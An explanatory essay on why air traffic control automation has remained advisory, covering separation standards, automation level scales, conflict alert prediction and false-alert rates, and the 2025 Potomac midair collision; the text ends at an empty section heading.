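# Why air traffic control automation has remained largely advisory

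## How aircraft are kept apart and who decides

Air traffic control keeps aircraft at safe distances from one another and brings them to the runways in order. The organizations that provide it are called air navigation service providers. They include the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), a government agency, in the United States, NAV CANADA in Canada and NATS in Britain. Computers have supported controllers since the 1960s. They process radar signals, warn when aircraft are about to come too close, predict flight paths, calculate arrival times and suggest route changes. Almost all of these tools are advisory, meaning that their output has no effect on an aircraft until a human adopts it. A controller still decides which way an aircraft should turn and when.

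*Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997) began with a worry among members of a congressional subcommittee that automation could leave controllers too little involved to monitor traffic or step in after a failure. Much of the American system's equipment has changed in the nearly thirty years since, but the basic division of labour the report describes is still in use.

### Facilities, sectors and distances

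Tower controllers handle aircraft on taxiways and runways and during take-off and landing. Approach controllers, who work in a facility Americans call a TRACON, manage the crowded airspace around one or more airports, guiding departures up towards their cruising path and arrivals down. En route centres control the long middle part of the flight between these areas.

Each facility divides its airspace into sectors, and a controller or small team is responsible for each one. When an aircraft nears the edge of a sector, the controller hands it off to the next. The FAA's *General Control*, a chapter of the standing order for American controllers, requires a controller to remove any potential conflict with other traffic for which he or she is responsible before transferring an aircraft. A conflict is a predicted or actual loss of the required distance between two aircraft. The pilot normally changes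 radio frequency before crossing the boundary, and a controller must coordinate with the neighbouring controller before turning an aircraft in a way that affects the neighbour's sector.

This coordination limits how much additional traffic a provider can handle by hiring more controllers and dividing the airspace into smaller sectors. Every new boundary adds hand-offs and conversations, and past some point the extra work cancels the gain. The National Research Council judged in 1997 that many of the most congested regions had already taken this approach about as far as was practicable, and some people therefore saw automation as the best way to handle more traffic.

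Controllers must keep a minimum distance, called separation, between aircraft. Either horizontal or vertical separation is normally enough, so two airliners may pass over the same spot at the same moment if one is far enough above the other. The usual vertical minimum is 1,000 feet, according to Flying's *Separation Standards*, a primer for pilots. The horizontal minimum depends largely on how precisely the equipment can locate the aircraft. The FAA's *Radar Separation* gives 3 nautical miles for an approach facility using a single ordinary radar if the aircraft is less than 40 miles from the antenna, and 5 miles beyond that. En route centres generally use 5 miles, or 10 for the few aircraft at 60,000 feet and above, but may use 3 at lower altitudes where surveillance is good enough.

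The FAA reduces the minimum to 2.5 miles on final approach, within 10 miles of the runway, if several conditions are met. One is that landing aircraft occupy the runway for no more than 50 seconds on average. Aircraft following large ones need more separation because of the turbulence large aircraft leave behind. A small aircraft landing behind one in the "heavy" class must have 6 miles of separation at the threshold.

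Two jets flying head-on at 450 knots each close at 15 nautical miles a minute, so they would cover the five-mile minimum in 20 seconds. A controller therefore has to see a conflict several minutes ahead. Larger minima would give controllers more time but allow fewer flights, and the National Research Council points out that total safety would require not flying at all.

### Clearances and their force

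Controllers direct aircraft by issuing clearances, which are authorisations or instructions to the pilot, such as a heading, an altitude or permission to land. They traditionally issue them by voice radio. Where both ends have the equipment, they can instead use data link, which carries messages as text between the controller's workstation and the cockpit. When the National Research Council described data link in 1997, airlines already used it for messages between aircraft and dispatchers, but it was not yet in general use for clearances.

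On a shared radio frequency, pilots overhear what the controller tells everyone else and learn from it where the traffic is. They lose some of that information when text messages sent by data link replace voice. Data link also connects computers on the ground directly with those in the aircraft, so information from a machine at one end can reach the other end without the pilot or without the controller knowing about it. This can't happen over voice radio, because somebody has to speak.

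A pilot who has obtained a clearance must follow it. The US regulation, *Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions* in the eCFR, allows deviation only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to an instruction from the aircraft's collision-avoidance system. Pilots can still request another course of action, but in its guidance to them the FAA expects them to cooperate with the controller so that the request does not disrupt traffic.

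Controllers gained much of their authority over airline traffic after two airliners, both at 21,000 feet, collided over the Grand Canyon in June 1956. The National Research Council traces to that collision both the introduction of positive control by radar and the requirement that all airliners fly under instrument flight rules, under which controllers direct traffic. Private pilots in good weather can still choose to fly in airspace where no controller separates them from other aircraft.

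### Three layers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for aviation, divides collision prevention into three layers. Its *ATM Operational Concept Document*, a vision of air traffic management up to and beyond 2025, calls them strategic conflict management, separation provision and collision avoidance. ICAO doesn't specify when each layer applies, but they roughly correspond to hours, minutes and seconds before a possible collision.

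Flow planning, which makes up much of the first layer, is done hours ahead to prevent more aircraft from arriving somewhere than the airspace or runways can take. The decisions are made by traffic managers, who balance demand and capacity over a wide area. In the United States, national traffic managers at a command centre in Virginia use the day's weather and expected traffic to set national patterns that the facilities below must work within. A traffic manager can keep a flight waiting at its departure airport or limit how many aircraft enter a region, but does not tell one aircraft to turn away from another.

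That second job, separation, belongs to the controller, who usually works minutes ahead. The FAA tells controllers to give first priority to separating aircraft and issuing safety alerts. ICAO breaks separation into four steps: detecting the conflict, formulating a solution, implementing it by communicating it and starting any change of path, and monitoring the result. A computer can take over one of these steps without the others. Decision authority, the power to settle what an aircraft will do as distinct from computing or proposing it, is exercised between the second and third steps.

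Collision avoidance is the last resort, when separation has already failed and only seconds remain, and authority then moves into the cockpit. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system that airliners carry, works independently of the ground and can issue a resolution advisory, which tells the pilot to climb, descend or limit vertical speed. Although it is called an advisory, the pilot must normally obey it. Once the crew reports that it is following the advisory, the controller may not issue contrary instructions, according to the FAA paragraph reproduced as *TCAS Resolution Advisories*.

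ICAO keeps this last layer strictly separate from the second. Designers may not count collision-avoidance systems when they calculate whether separation is safe enough, so a provider cannot justify smaller distances by arguing that TCAS would prevent a collision if separation failed. IFATCA, the international federation of controllers' associations, likewise cautioned system designers to respect the differences between the layers.

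Responsibility for separation can pass from one party to another. ICAO calls whoever holds it the "separator" and requires that everyone know who that is before the need arises. In American practice, a controller may let a pilot who has another aircraft in sight keep clear of it by eye, and in a formation flight the leader and the other pilots are responsible for the distances between themselves. In both cases, responsibility passes from the controller to other humans. Separation by eye can fail, as it did in San Diego in 1978, when the crew of a Boeing 727 misidentified the small aircraft they believed they were watching and hit it.

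ICAO's text allows considerably more automation than a rule requiring a person to approve every turn would. It describes the separator as an "agent", makes the airspace user the default choice unless safety or the design of the system calls for a separation service, and provides for intervention by "an automated system" as well as by people. Humans are responsible for managing and monitoring the whole system and intervening when necessary, and their role is essential and "where necessary, central". 2025 has passed, and the separator for ordinary airline traffic is still a human controller.

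### One flight, gate to gate

An airliner on a two-hour domestic flight meets computers at nearly every stage. They do four different things: compute, warn, propose and act.

Before departure the airline files a flight plan. Ground computers store it and send it to the controllers who will need it (*compute*). These details were once written by hand on a paper strip for each flight. Traffic managers use forecasts of demand and weather to decide whether the flight must wait.

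A ground controller then clears the aircraft to taxi, and a local controller clears it for take-off. Surface surveillance can alert the tower to a possible collision on the runway (*warn*). At some airports, red lights in the pavement turn on automatically when a runway is unsafe to enter (*act*). This is one of the few cases in which ground automation signals pilots directly rather than through a controller.

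After take-off, the approach facility's computer labels the aircraft on the radar display with its identity and altitude (*compute*). If the aircraft comes too close to terrain or other traffic, an alarm sounds for the controller (*warn*). The National Research Council notes that the conflict alarm does not include a recommended remedy and that controllers resolve the problem as they see fit.

In cruise, the computer passes the flight from sector to sector by automated hand-off (*act*), which replaces a spoken exchange between two controllers and does not change the aircraft's path. A conflict probe, a ground tool that compares planned trajectories up to about 20 minutes ahead, gives early warning of possible conflicts (*warn*). On board, the flight management system calculates the most efficient altitude from the wind, the temperature and the aircraft's weight (*compute*). On its own, the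 system would adjust the altitude almost continuously as the aircraft burned fuel, but the pilot has to ask the controller for a change. Several pilots may request the same level, so the controller decides who gets it.

Computer proposals are most useful during descent. Controllers cannot normally hold aircraft near the airport until a landing slot opens, so they have to adjust speeds while the aircraft are still far away. They do this through metering, in which a computer proposes a time for each arrival to cross a fixed point and the controller turns that time into speeds and headings. The aircraft's own equipment may fly the landing in fog, but a tower controller clears it to land, and a ground controller directs it to the gate.

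No ground computer changed the aircraft's flight path on its own at any stage of this ordinary flight. If TCAS had issued a resolution advisory, the crew would have followed that automated instruction instead of the controller's clearance.

### The tools by date

Most of the dates below come from the National Research Council. The 1995 entry comes from the FAA's *Notification to Air Traffic Control (ATC) of Deviations From ATC Clearances* (1995), which put an existing policy into regulation. The last entry comes from the FAA (2026).

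| Date | Development in the United States |
|---|---|
| 1960s | Automated radar processing for approach controllers |
| 1970s | Automated hand-offs between sectors; low-altitude warnings for controllers |
| 1976 | Conflict alert, the ground system's warning that two aircraft are about to lose separation |
| 1990s | TCAS in general airline use |
| 1995 | Federal rule confirms that pilots may leave a clearance to follow TCAS |
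| 1997 | Computer tools for scheduling and spacing arrivals under evaluation at selected sites |
| July 2026 | Latest change to the FAA's standing order for controllers takes effect |

Conflict probes and metering came into wider use after 1997. The FAA now tells controllers to prefer automation procedures when workload, communications and equipment permit, so reluctance among the agency's leaders is unlikely to fully explain why the tools remain advisory.

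The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) recommended lower levels of automation for tasks with more uncertain outcomes. An automated hand-off is predictable and carries little risk, but a pilot who receives an automated clearance may be unable to comply or may follow it incorrectly. The argument is sensible, but it doesn't settle how long the restriction should last. Better prediction and more reliable data links might reduce the uncertainty until there is no longer a reason for a human to decide. Human authority would then be a lag that ends once evidence, approval, equipment and training catch up with the technology. It would be a durable check if the limit remained even after a system had outperformed the controller.

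Traffic managers already rely heavily on computers to plan flows, and pilots follow a computer's instructions in the last seconds before a possible collision. It is puzzling that humans still handle separation, the layer between these two, even though the tools for it have kept improving.

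## What "advisory" means, and the scales that grade automation

An advisory tool affects an aircraft only when a human acts on its output, for example by speaking the clearance over the radio or pressing the key that sends it. The quickest way to classify a system is therefore to ask what happens to the aircraft if the human does nothing. If a computer suggests a turn and the aircraft stays on its present heading because the controller is busy elsewhere, the tool is advisory.

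The FAA's *Automation* (2003), a chapter of the agency's human factors design standard, defines automation as a device or system independently accomplishing a function that a human used to carry out. A program that draws radar tracks fits that definition, and so does one that picks the best of a thousand possible reroutes. Despite their difference in sophistication, neither moves an aircraft unless a person acts on what it produces.

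An alert is advisory because it has no effect if the controller ignores it, but it contains no proposal for the controller to accept or refuse.

Now suppose the computer will send the turn in ten seconds unless the controller cancels it. A proposal that takes effect when the controller does nothing is not advisory, even though the controller can veto it.

In delegated execution, the human decides what should happen and the machine carries it out. A controller might approve a new altitude and leave the computer to send it by data link. The controller keeps decision authority, because the aircraft's altitude doesn't change until the controller approves it. Decision authority moves if the controller hands a whole group of aircraft to the computer to guide, because the computer then chooses each turn and the controller can only override it. Under full autonomy, the system decides and acts without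 human approval or supervision. *ATM Automation* (2016), guidance from the UK Civil Aviation Authority, also reserves "autonomy" for independence in making decisions and treats "automation" as the broader term.

Not everyone considers a system advisory just because a human must approve its choices. A paper from MITRE, an American non-profit research organisation, summarises five modes that Endsley and Kiris proposed in 1995. In "decision support" mode, the system suggests and the human decides and acts. In "consensual" mode, the human only concurs, and Endsley and Kiris count the system as the decision-maker. That seems too strong if the human can withhold consent, but concurring takes less thought than deciding. A National Research Council panel had the same worry in 1998. It wanted automation of the riskier decisions to stop at a suggestion, and it advised that controllers carry out a computer's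 preferred option by hand or voice, because doing so would encourage them to review it.

### Ten levels and four stages

Most attempts to grade these arrangements descend from a scale by Sheridan and Verplank (1978), in *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*. Their subject was the remote control of underwater vehicles and manipulator arms. The ten levels are best known in the form given by Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, which runs roughly as follows:

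1. The computer gives no help.
2. It offers a full set of options.
3. It narrows the options to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the human approves.
6. It allows the human a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, then informs the human.
8. It acts, and informs the human only if asked.
9. It acts, and informs the human only if it decides to.
10. It decides everything and acts without regard to the human.

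Decision authority passes to the machine between levels 5 and 6, the only step at which the human's silence changes from refusing an action to allowing it. On the scale, this step looks the same size as any other.

The scale also has no good place for an alert. A conflict alert offers no options, which puts it at level 1, yet it clearly helps. The ten levels describe choosing and acting but cover little of the work that comes before. Parasuraman and colleagues therefore divided a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A conflict probe, for example, is highly automated in the first two stages and leaves the other two to the controller.

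SESAR, the European Union's research programme for air traffic management, turned the four stages into a grid, with a separate scale of automation levels for each stage. In *Not all or nothing, not all the same*, Save (2014) describes how his project examined 26 automated functions, some on the ground and some in aircraft. Each scale starts at a manual level 0. Above that, acquiring and analysing information have five levels each (A1 to A5 and B1 to B5), deciding has six (C1 to C6) and acting has eight (D1 to D8).

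The grid shows which stages a change in equipment affects. Save grades a TCAS resolution advisory at C4, "low-level automatic decision making". When the pilot flies the manoeuvre by hand, the acting stage is at D2. When Airbus connected TCAS to the autopilot, the acting stage rose to D6 and the deciding stage stayed at C4. The crew must still monitor the manoeuvre and can disconnect the autopilot.

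Save also found that the ground systems in his sample mostly acquired and analysed information, while the aircraft systems mostly acted. He attributes this to the jobs, because pilots carry out actions whereas controllers monitor, plan and communicate. If he is right, ground automation looks backward partly because it is being compared with automation for different tasks. The difference in tasks can't explain everything, though, since choosing a heading to resolve a conflict is a decision that a computer could in principle make.

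These scales describe systems better than they guide anyone in building them. Canellas and Haga (2020), writing about automated cars, cite Sheridan's later statement that he never meant his levels as "a prescription for designing automation". Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, doubt that such frameworks offer useful input to the design of highly automated systems. A higher level of automation does not always work better, either. According to Save, tools that raised conflict warnings automatically worked well in simple airspace. Where many aircraft were climbing and descending, predictions were poorer, and a less automated version did better because it produced fewer nuisance alerts.

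### Europe's levels and target dates

The SESAR Joint Undertaking (SESAR JU), the partnership that runs the research programme, uses a simpler scale in its planning. Its *European ATM Master Plan* (2025) has five levels, from 0 to 4. The human has full authority at levels 0 to 2, partial authority at level 3 and limited authority at level 4. At level 2, the computer carries out a solution that the controller has validated. At level 3, the computer selects and implements the solution itself, and the controller supervises.

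The plan pairs these levels with those of EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, which grade artificial intelligence by how much agency and oversight the human keeps. EASA has six levels, because each of its three main levels is split into A and B. Level 1 is assistance to a human, level 2 is teamwork between human and machine, and level 3 is advanced automation. The levels apply only to systems that use AI. SESAR JU expects simple tasks to reach high levels of automation without AI, so a conventional program could act entirely on its own and have no EASA AI level. EASA's rules for approving a system are separate from these levels and concern the evidence a developer must supply.

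The table aligns the scales. SESAR JU paired the Master Plan's levels with EASA's. The other matches are approximate and based on comparing the definitions.

| Arrangement | Stages the computer handles | Sheridan and Verplank | SESAR grid, deciding stage | Master Plan | EASA AI level | Target for Europe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human decides, using information and alerts from the computer | Acquiring, analysing | 1 | C0–C1 | 0 | 1A | 2030 |
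| Computer offers options; human chooses and acts | The same, with help in deciding | 2–4 | C2–C3 | 1 | 1B | None |
| Computer proposes a solution and carries it out once the human approves | The same, plus acting on approval | 5 | C2–C3 | 2 | 2A | 2035 |
| Computer decides and acts; human supervises and can override | All four, under supervision | 6–7 | C4 | 3 | 2B | None |
| Computer decides and acts silently within set limits and asks for supervision outside them | All four, within limits | 8–9 | C5 | 4 | 3A | 2045, some phases of flight |
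| Computer decides and acts; no human can override | All four | 10 | C6 | No counterpart | 3B | None |

The dates come from SESAR JU's *Automation roadmap*, and as of October 2026 all of them are in the future. Meeting the 2030 target would require very little change. The Master Plan describes computers as already widely gathering and analysing information in 2025, which is level 0, so the main novelty by 2030 would be more machine learning inside the tools. A single figure for a whole continent also hides differences between airports. At some, arrival managers, which propose times or speeds for incoming aircraft, already support decisions.

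Reaching Level 2 by 2035 is more demanding. In 2025, controllers had limited help from conflict detection and resolution tools, and they gave most clearances by voice. Data link could carry simple clearances to aircraft in cruise, but pilots could not load them directly into the aircraft's systems. SESAR JU plans to reach Level 2 with better trajectory prediction, speech recognition, tools that direct the controller's attention, and more complex clearances by data link.

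The roadmap's plans for 2045 rely on new control platforms that are still in research. An interviewee in a magazine from CANSO, the trade association of air navigation service providers, says predictive and decision-support tools are in shadow trials and early operation at a few providers. SESAR JU's *Executive Summary* concedes that innovation and deployment are "not up to speed" with traffic growth.

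Europe could meet its 2035 target in full and on time, and the automation used to separate aircraft would still be advisory, because at level 2 nothing reaches the aircraft until a controller approves it. Only the 2045 target would transfer decision authority to a machine, and only for certain phases of flight.

### Hard cases

In an *automatic handoff* between sectors, the computer starts the transfer without waiting for a controller to ask. On the American system, the receiving controller normally accepts with a keystroke. The handoff changes only who is responsible for the aircraft, so the computer performs an administrative action and makes no decision about separation.

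A *ground delay programme* holds flights at their departure airports when too many are heading for the same destination. Traffic managers decide whether to start one and how many arrivals per hour to allow. Software then gives each flight a departure time, which nobody approves individually. The programme as a whole is advisory until a traffic manager adopts it, but setting each flight's departure time is delegated execution, because a computer applies a policy that a human has set.

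A proposal that controllers accept nearly every time remains formally advisory, but the acceptance rate doesn't show whether they are still deciding. Suppose 10 of 1,000 proposals are unsafe. A controller who checks them all properly rejects those 10 and accepts the other 990. One who rejects 10 at random has the same 99 per cent acceptance rate but lets through, on average, 9.9 of the 10 unsafe ones. To tell the two apart, someone has to find out what happened to the unsafe proposals, perhaps by planting a few in a simulator.

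A *proposal that no one has time to check* is even harder to call advice. The controller has to read it, compare it with the traffic and, if it is wrong, find an alternative. If that takes 40 seconds and the aircraft must turn within 30, the controller can only accept or refuse blindly, and refusing leaves the conflict unresolved. The National Research Council made the related point that the danger of an automation failure depends on how far the available time exceeds the time people need to recover. A veto is likewise of little use if it expires before anyone can judge the proposal.

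In the last two cases, the rules name a human who decides, but in practice the computer determines the result. In 2016 the Civil Aviation Authority noted that there had been very little automation of decision-making, but warned that as workload rose and users grew more confident, automation could become, and perhaps already had become, a "decision maker by proxy". The Flight Safety Foundation's *Interacting With Automation* reports the same regulator's view that controllers will retain a central position of operational authority. Both statements can be true, because controllers can hold authority without exercising it.

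A tool can also have less influence than its designers intended. Save compared two versions of an arrival manager that gave controllers the same formal authority. One told the controller roughly how much time an aircraft should gain or lose, and the other gave an exact speed and a time to begin descent. Terrain and route layout often prevented controllers from following the exact instructions, and then they could only bypass the tool. They preferred the less specific version, which left them several ways to reach the same result.

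### What a check and a lag each predict

A durable human check on automation would remain even after the machine was proven to perform better, whereas a lag in adoption would end. The two look the same today because a controller gives the clearance in either case, so telling them apart requires asking what would happen as conditions changed.

A computer that is better than a controller on an ordinary afternoon may do worse in a thunderstorm or after a radar failure. The fair comparison is usually with a controller who already has good tools. SESAR JU says in its roadmap that automation should handle situations at least as well as when a human is involved, which is about the right standard. If people keep authority because the human and computer together still outperform the computer alone, that is no evidence that anything would keep them in charge once the computer alone did better.

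If humans keep authority only because adoption is lagging, we would expect them to give it up task by task, fairly soon after a particular obstacle is removed. A provider with data link, approval and trained staff would let its computers do things that a provider lacking these does not. Critics would ask for specific evidence and drop their objection when they got it.

If the advisory limit is a durable check, controllers would keep the final say even where those obstacles are gone. Regulators would require a human regardless of the machine's record, and even long-term plans would stop at the level where a person approves each action. People would defend the limit with reasons that would still apply if the machine performed better, such as that a person must be answerable for a collision.

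By this standard, the Master Plan treats human authority largely as a temporary lag, since it aims for level 4 in some phases of flight. Even there, it keeps a human "safeguarder", and any intervention by that person returns the system to level 3. Ambitious target dates and declarations that humans will always be in charge are both weak evidence of whether authority will move, so long as nobody has had to choose between a controller and a machine proven to be better.

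Fifty years of human control also proves little, because both explanations fit it. The lag explanation is especially hard to disprove, since its defenders can always find one more thing that isn't ready. It can be tested only if they name the obstacle in advance and somebody then removes it. The check explanation has a different weakness, because controllers may keep approving every clearance long after they stop examining them. Human approval is a check in practice only if it stops some bad proposals that would otherwise have reached an aircraft.

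## Conflict alerts and trajectory prediction

A computer has to detect a conflict before it can propose a resolution. The basic calculation takes a few lines of algebra, but it assumes that both aircraft will keep their current speed and direction, and aircraft in busy airspace often change one or both.

### Closest approach

Let **r** be the position of one aircraft relative to another, and **v** its relative velocity (its own velocity minus the other's). If neither aircraft turns or changes speed, their relative position after a time t is **r** + **v**t. The square of the distance between them is then

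**r·r** + 2t(**r·v**) + t²(**v·v**)

where the dot means multiplying the matching components of two vectors and adding the results. This quantity stops falling and starts to rise at

t = −(**r·v**)/(**v·v**)

and the miss distance is |**r** + **v**t| at that moment. A negative t means the aircraft have already passed and are moving apart.

Suppose two airliners at the same altitude are flying towards each other at 480 knots each. They are 40 nautical miles apart along their track and 4 miles apart sideways. They close at 16 miles a minute, so the relative position **r** is (40, 4) and the relative velocity **v** is (−16, 0). Then **r·v** is −640 and **v·v** is 256, so the time to closest approach, t, is 2.5 minutes. The aircraft will then be 4 miles apart. En route controllers generally have to keep aircraft at the same altitude at least 5 miles apart, so this is a conflict.

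Now suppose each aircraft's heading is wrong by 2 degrees. Over the 20 miles each one flies before they pass, that error moves it 0.7 miles sideways. If both errors widen the gap, the aircraft pass 5.4 miles apart and there was never a conflict. If both narrow it, they pass 2.6 miles apart. The errors may also cancel. Two and a half minutes before they pass, nobody can tell from the geometry alone which of these will happen.

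### Wind, climb and intent

Radar shows an aircraft's current ground speed, but the wind may be different further along its route. A 10-knot error in ground speed shifts the predicted position by 0.4 miles after 2.5 minutes and by 3.3 miles after 20 minutes. For the head-on pair above, this error mostly changes the predicted time at which they pass. For aircraft on crossing paths, it changes how close they are predicted to come, which depends on whether they reach the crossing point at the same time.

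Altitude is often harder to predict. If a computer predicts that an airliner will climb at 2,000 feet a minute but it climbs at 1,500, then after two minutes the airliner is 1,000 feet lower than predicted, an error as large as the minimum vertical separation.

Better navigation has reduced some of the sideways error. Kent, De Ath and colleagues (2026), in *A Future Capabilities Agent for Tactical Air Traffic Control*, point out that aircraft on GPS-guided routes stay within a bounded distance of their intended track, so most of the remaining uncertainty is in their timing. This helps much less when a controller turns aircraft off these routes to fit them into a landing sequence.

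Predictions can also be wrong because the computer lacks information about an aircraft's intent. An aircraft that is about to level off looks the same as one that will keep climbing. *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, a 2007 FAA study by Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai, gives the example of two aircraft heading for the same point from opposite directions. One will turn away in 12 seconds, but the computer has no information about the turn, so it raises an alert for a problem that is about to disappear. Even after a turn begins, the computer has to wait for new radar data to detect it. The long-range radars in the study updated every 12 seconds, in which time a 480-knot aircraft covers 1.6 nautical miles.

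### Conflict alert and conflict probe

A conflict alert system projects each aircraft's position forward for a set time and raises an alarm if any projected positions are too close together. The real algorithms are much more complicated than this, since they must also handle noisy radar data and manoeuvring aircraft.

Near airports, the conflict alert warns of unsafe proximity, and controllers can't use it to maintain the legal minimum separation. According to Tang's NASA study, *Tactical Separation and Safety Alerting System for Terminal Airspace*, the version used by approach facilities looks 40 seconds ahead. It protects only 0.5 to 1.2 miles horizontally and 275 to 375 feet vertically, depending on how close the aircraft are to the runway. The normal radar minimum in this airspace is about 3 miles, so aircraft can lose separation before the alert sounds, or without it sounding at all.

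A conflict probe builds a trajectory for each flight from the flight plan, forecast winds and a model of how that type of aircraft climbs and descends, because it predicts too far ahead to simply extend the current track. The FAA's first widely used probe was the User Request Evaluation Tool (URET). The agency later built the probe into En Route Automation Modernization (ERAM), the main computer system in its en route centres. A controller can also use the probe to check whether a change, such as a new altitude requested by a pilot, would create a conflict before giving the clearance.

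The probe's usefulness depends partly on who can see it. URET mainly served the assistant controller in a two-person team. In *Evaluations of conflict probe alert reliability requirements* (2016), eight controllers worked 12 simulated sessions with the probe on different displays. Technical faults made its alerts less reliable than the researchers had planned. The controllers used the probe only when it was on the radar controller's own display. It improved their performance there, but they found the excess alerts a nuisance.

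### Missed and false alerts

An alert has to come early enough for the controller and pilot to act on it. Allendoerfer and colleagues cite research in which a radio exchange about a manoeuvre took about 11 seconds on average, and an aircraft set up for landing needed another 10 to 12 seconds to level off and start climbing. They conclude that the controller and pilot together need at least 20 seconds, and probably more. Predicting trajectories further ahead gives them more time but also produces more false alerts about aircraft that were going to turn away anyway.

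Even an accurate system produces mostly false alerts if real conflicts are rare. In a hypothetical example, a computer checks 10,000 pairs of aircraft, 20 of which would lose separation if nobody acted. On a sensitive setting, it detects 95 per cent of the real conflicts and wrongly flags 1 per cent of the safe pairs. On a strict setting, it detects 80 per cent and wrongly flags 0.2 per cent.

| Setting | Real conflicts | Detected | Missed | False alerts | False share of all alerts |
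|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive | 20 | 19 | 1 | 100 | 84% |
| Strict | 20 | 16 | 4 | 20 | 56% |
| Sensitive, with ten times as many conflicts | 200 | 190 | 10 | 98 | 34% |

With the strict setting, the system gives 80 fewer false alerts but misses three more conflicts. Since a missed conflict can kill hundreds of people and a false alert takes a few seconds of attention, designers choose something like the sensitive setting. In the last row, the share of alerts that are false falls sharply because the traffic is more dangerous, even though the computer is no better than before.

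Only better prediction can reduce both kinds of error at once. Tang examined the 39 conflict alerts that involved traffic at the two main Dallas airports on one day in July 2014, excluding those set off by aircraft without flight plans. By his classification, 33 were false, which gives an estimate of 85 per cent, plus or minus 11 points. In 12 cases, the computer had projected an aircraft's track straight across the final approach path it was about to join. In 14 others, it did not account for an altitude restriction. Tang's prototype, which used the standard routes and altitude limits, raised none of those 26 alerts.

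In simulations of Los Angeles traffic, about 8 per cent of the prototype's alerts were false. The experimenters created conflicts on purpose, as in the last row of the table, which makes the improvement on the 85 per cent less impressive. The prototype gave less than 10 seconds' warning in about a fifth of the simulated losses of separation that it detected. The same-day comparison at Dallas is better evidence that information about intent helps.

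### Do controllers stop listening?

People who hear many false alarms may start to ignore the real ones, which psychologists call the "cry wolf" effect. Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009), in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, looked for it in records of real en route traffic. They used radar tracks for 495 conflict alerts to work out which alerts were true, whether an aircraft then changed course or altitude, and how quickly. Their conference paper, *Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), used 497 alerts from five facilities. If false alerts had this effect, controllers should have responded less often or more slowly to true alerts at the facilities with the most false ones.

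They found no such pattern. Overall, 45 per cent of the alerts were false, with rates ranging from 28 to 58 per cent. Centres with more false alerts did have more alerts without a response, but there was no evidence that controllers failed to respond to true alerts or responded to them late. Controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert went off. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the FAA did not need to change the algorithms substantially, except perhaps to help with conflicts that are hard to visualise. In those cases, controllers depended more on the system to warn them but complied less with its warnings.

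This is good evidence against a large cry-wolf effect in cruise airspace, but weaker evidence against a small one. The study compared only five facilities, which presumably differ in more than their false-alert rates. None had a false-alert rate near zero or near the rate Tang found at Dallas. The study also counted a response only when an aircraft's path changed, but controllers often respond by telling a pilot about the other aircraft. Allendoerfer and colleagues listened to the radio recordings and found that, among aircraft that got any response to a conflict alert, over 90 per cent got a traffic advisory or alert and only about a third got an instruction that changed their path.

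Allendoerfer and colleagues sampled 607 conflict alerts from five en route and 17 approach facilities. Controllers made no response to 62 per cent of the en route alerts and 44 per cent of the approach alerts, and none of these led to a recorded loss of separation through controller error. When controllers did respond, they did so before the alert 67 per cent of the time. The researchers estimated that 81 to 87 per cent of conflict alerts were nuisances, meaning that they gave the controller no useful information. The conflict in a nuisance alert may be real, with the controller already dealing with it. A year later the same researchers estimated the nuisance rate at 62 per cent for en route alerts and 44 per cent for approach alerts, which are the shares that drew no response (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008, *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*). The earlier estimate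 appears to also include alerts that came after the controller had acted.

They were more worried than Wickens and colleagues about the effects. The FAA had asked for their study after a mid-air collision and a near miss with an antenna in 2006, in which controllers seemed not to have noticed an alert or responded to it properly. Federal investigators had also linked 11 accidents between 2002 and 2006 to alerts that controllers missed or did not act on. At one facility, someone had muffled the speaker for low-altitude warnings with paper and masking tape. These findings don't contradict the statistics, because a controller could respond properly to several hundred alerts and still miss a critical one, which a sample of 500 or 600 would probably not include.

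Some false alerts have causes unrelated to predicting flight paths. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* reports that experts judged 313 of 315 alerts in West African upper airspace over 11 months to be false. The causes included a fault in how the system combined position data from different sensors.

### The alert at Reagan National

On the night of 29 January 2025, an Army Black Hawk helicopter and a PSA Airlines regional jet collided about half a mile from Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026) gives a second-by-second account of the conflict alert in the tower.

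About two minutes before the collision, the Army helicopter crew said they had the jet in sight, and the controller approved their request to keep clear of it by eye. The conflict alert began 26 seconds before the collision, when the aircraft were 1.6 miles apart, according to the NTSB's (2026) board meeting slides. The controller was finishing an exchange with another helicopter. Six seconds after the alert began, he asked the Army crew whether they had the jet in sight. Three seconds later he told them to pass behind it, but one of the pilots had pressed the transmit switch, so the crew missed most of the instruction. They again said they had the jet in sight and asked to keep clear of it by eye, and he approved. The alert stopped seven seconds before the collision and started again at impact.

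The controller responded to the alert with a question, which the NTSB criticized. It concluded that a standard safety alert, giving the other aircraft's position and an instruction to turn, climb or descend, would have allowed either crew to avert the collision. He was busy, and asking a question took less thought than composing that message.

The alert gave the controller little help. The tower's system uses three methods to detect conflicts, some predicting where aircraft will go and others using only their current positions. The alert looks and sounds the same whichever method triggers it, so the controller has to work out how serious the conflict is. Controllers at the tower told investigators that they often got alerts for aircraft that were already diverging, and the system had raised five in the 18 minutes before the collision. The NTSB recommended that the FAA make alerts reflect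 the severity of the conflict. An FAA manager testified that available software improvements could add different colours or sounds.

Allendoerfer and colleagues recommended alerts with several levels of urgency in 2007, a little over 17 years before the collision. This change would have left the controller's authority intact, so disagreement over who should decide cannot explain the delay. It might have saved some of the six seconds, but it would not have told the controller which turn to issue. The FAA had tested an aid for that in the early 1990s, which showed en route controllers a single recommended solution to each conflict alert. By 2007, according to Allendoerfer and colleagues, no FAA system explicitly told a controller what to do.

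### What prediction error explains about authority

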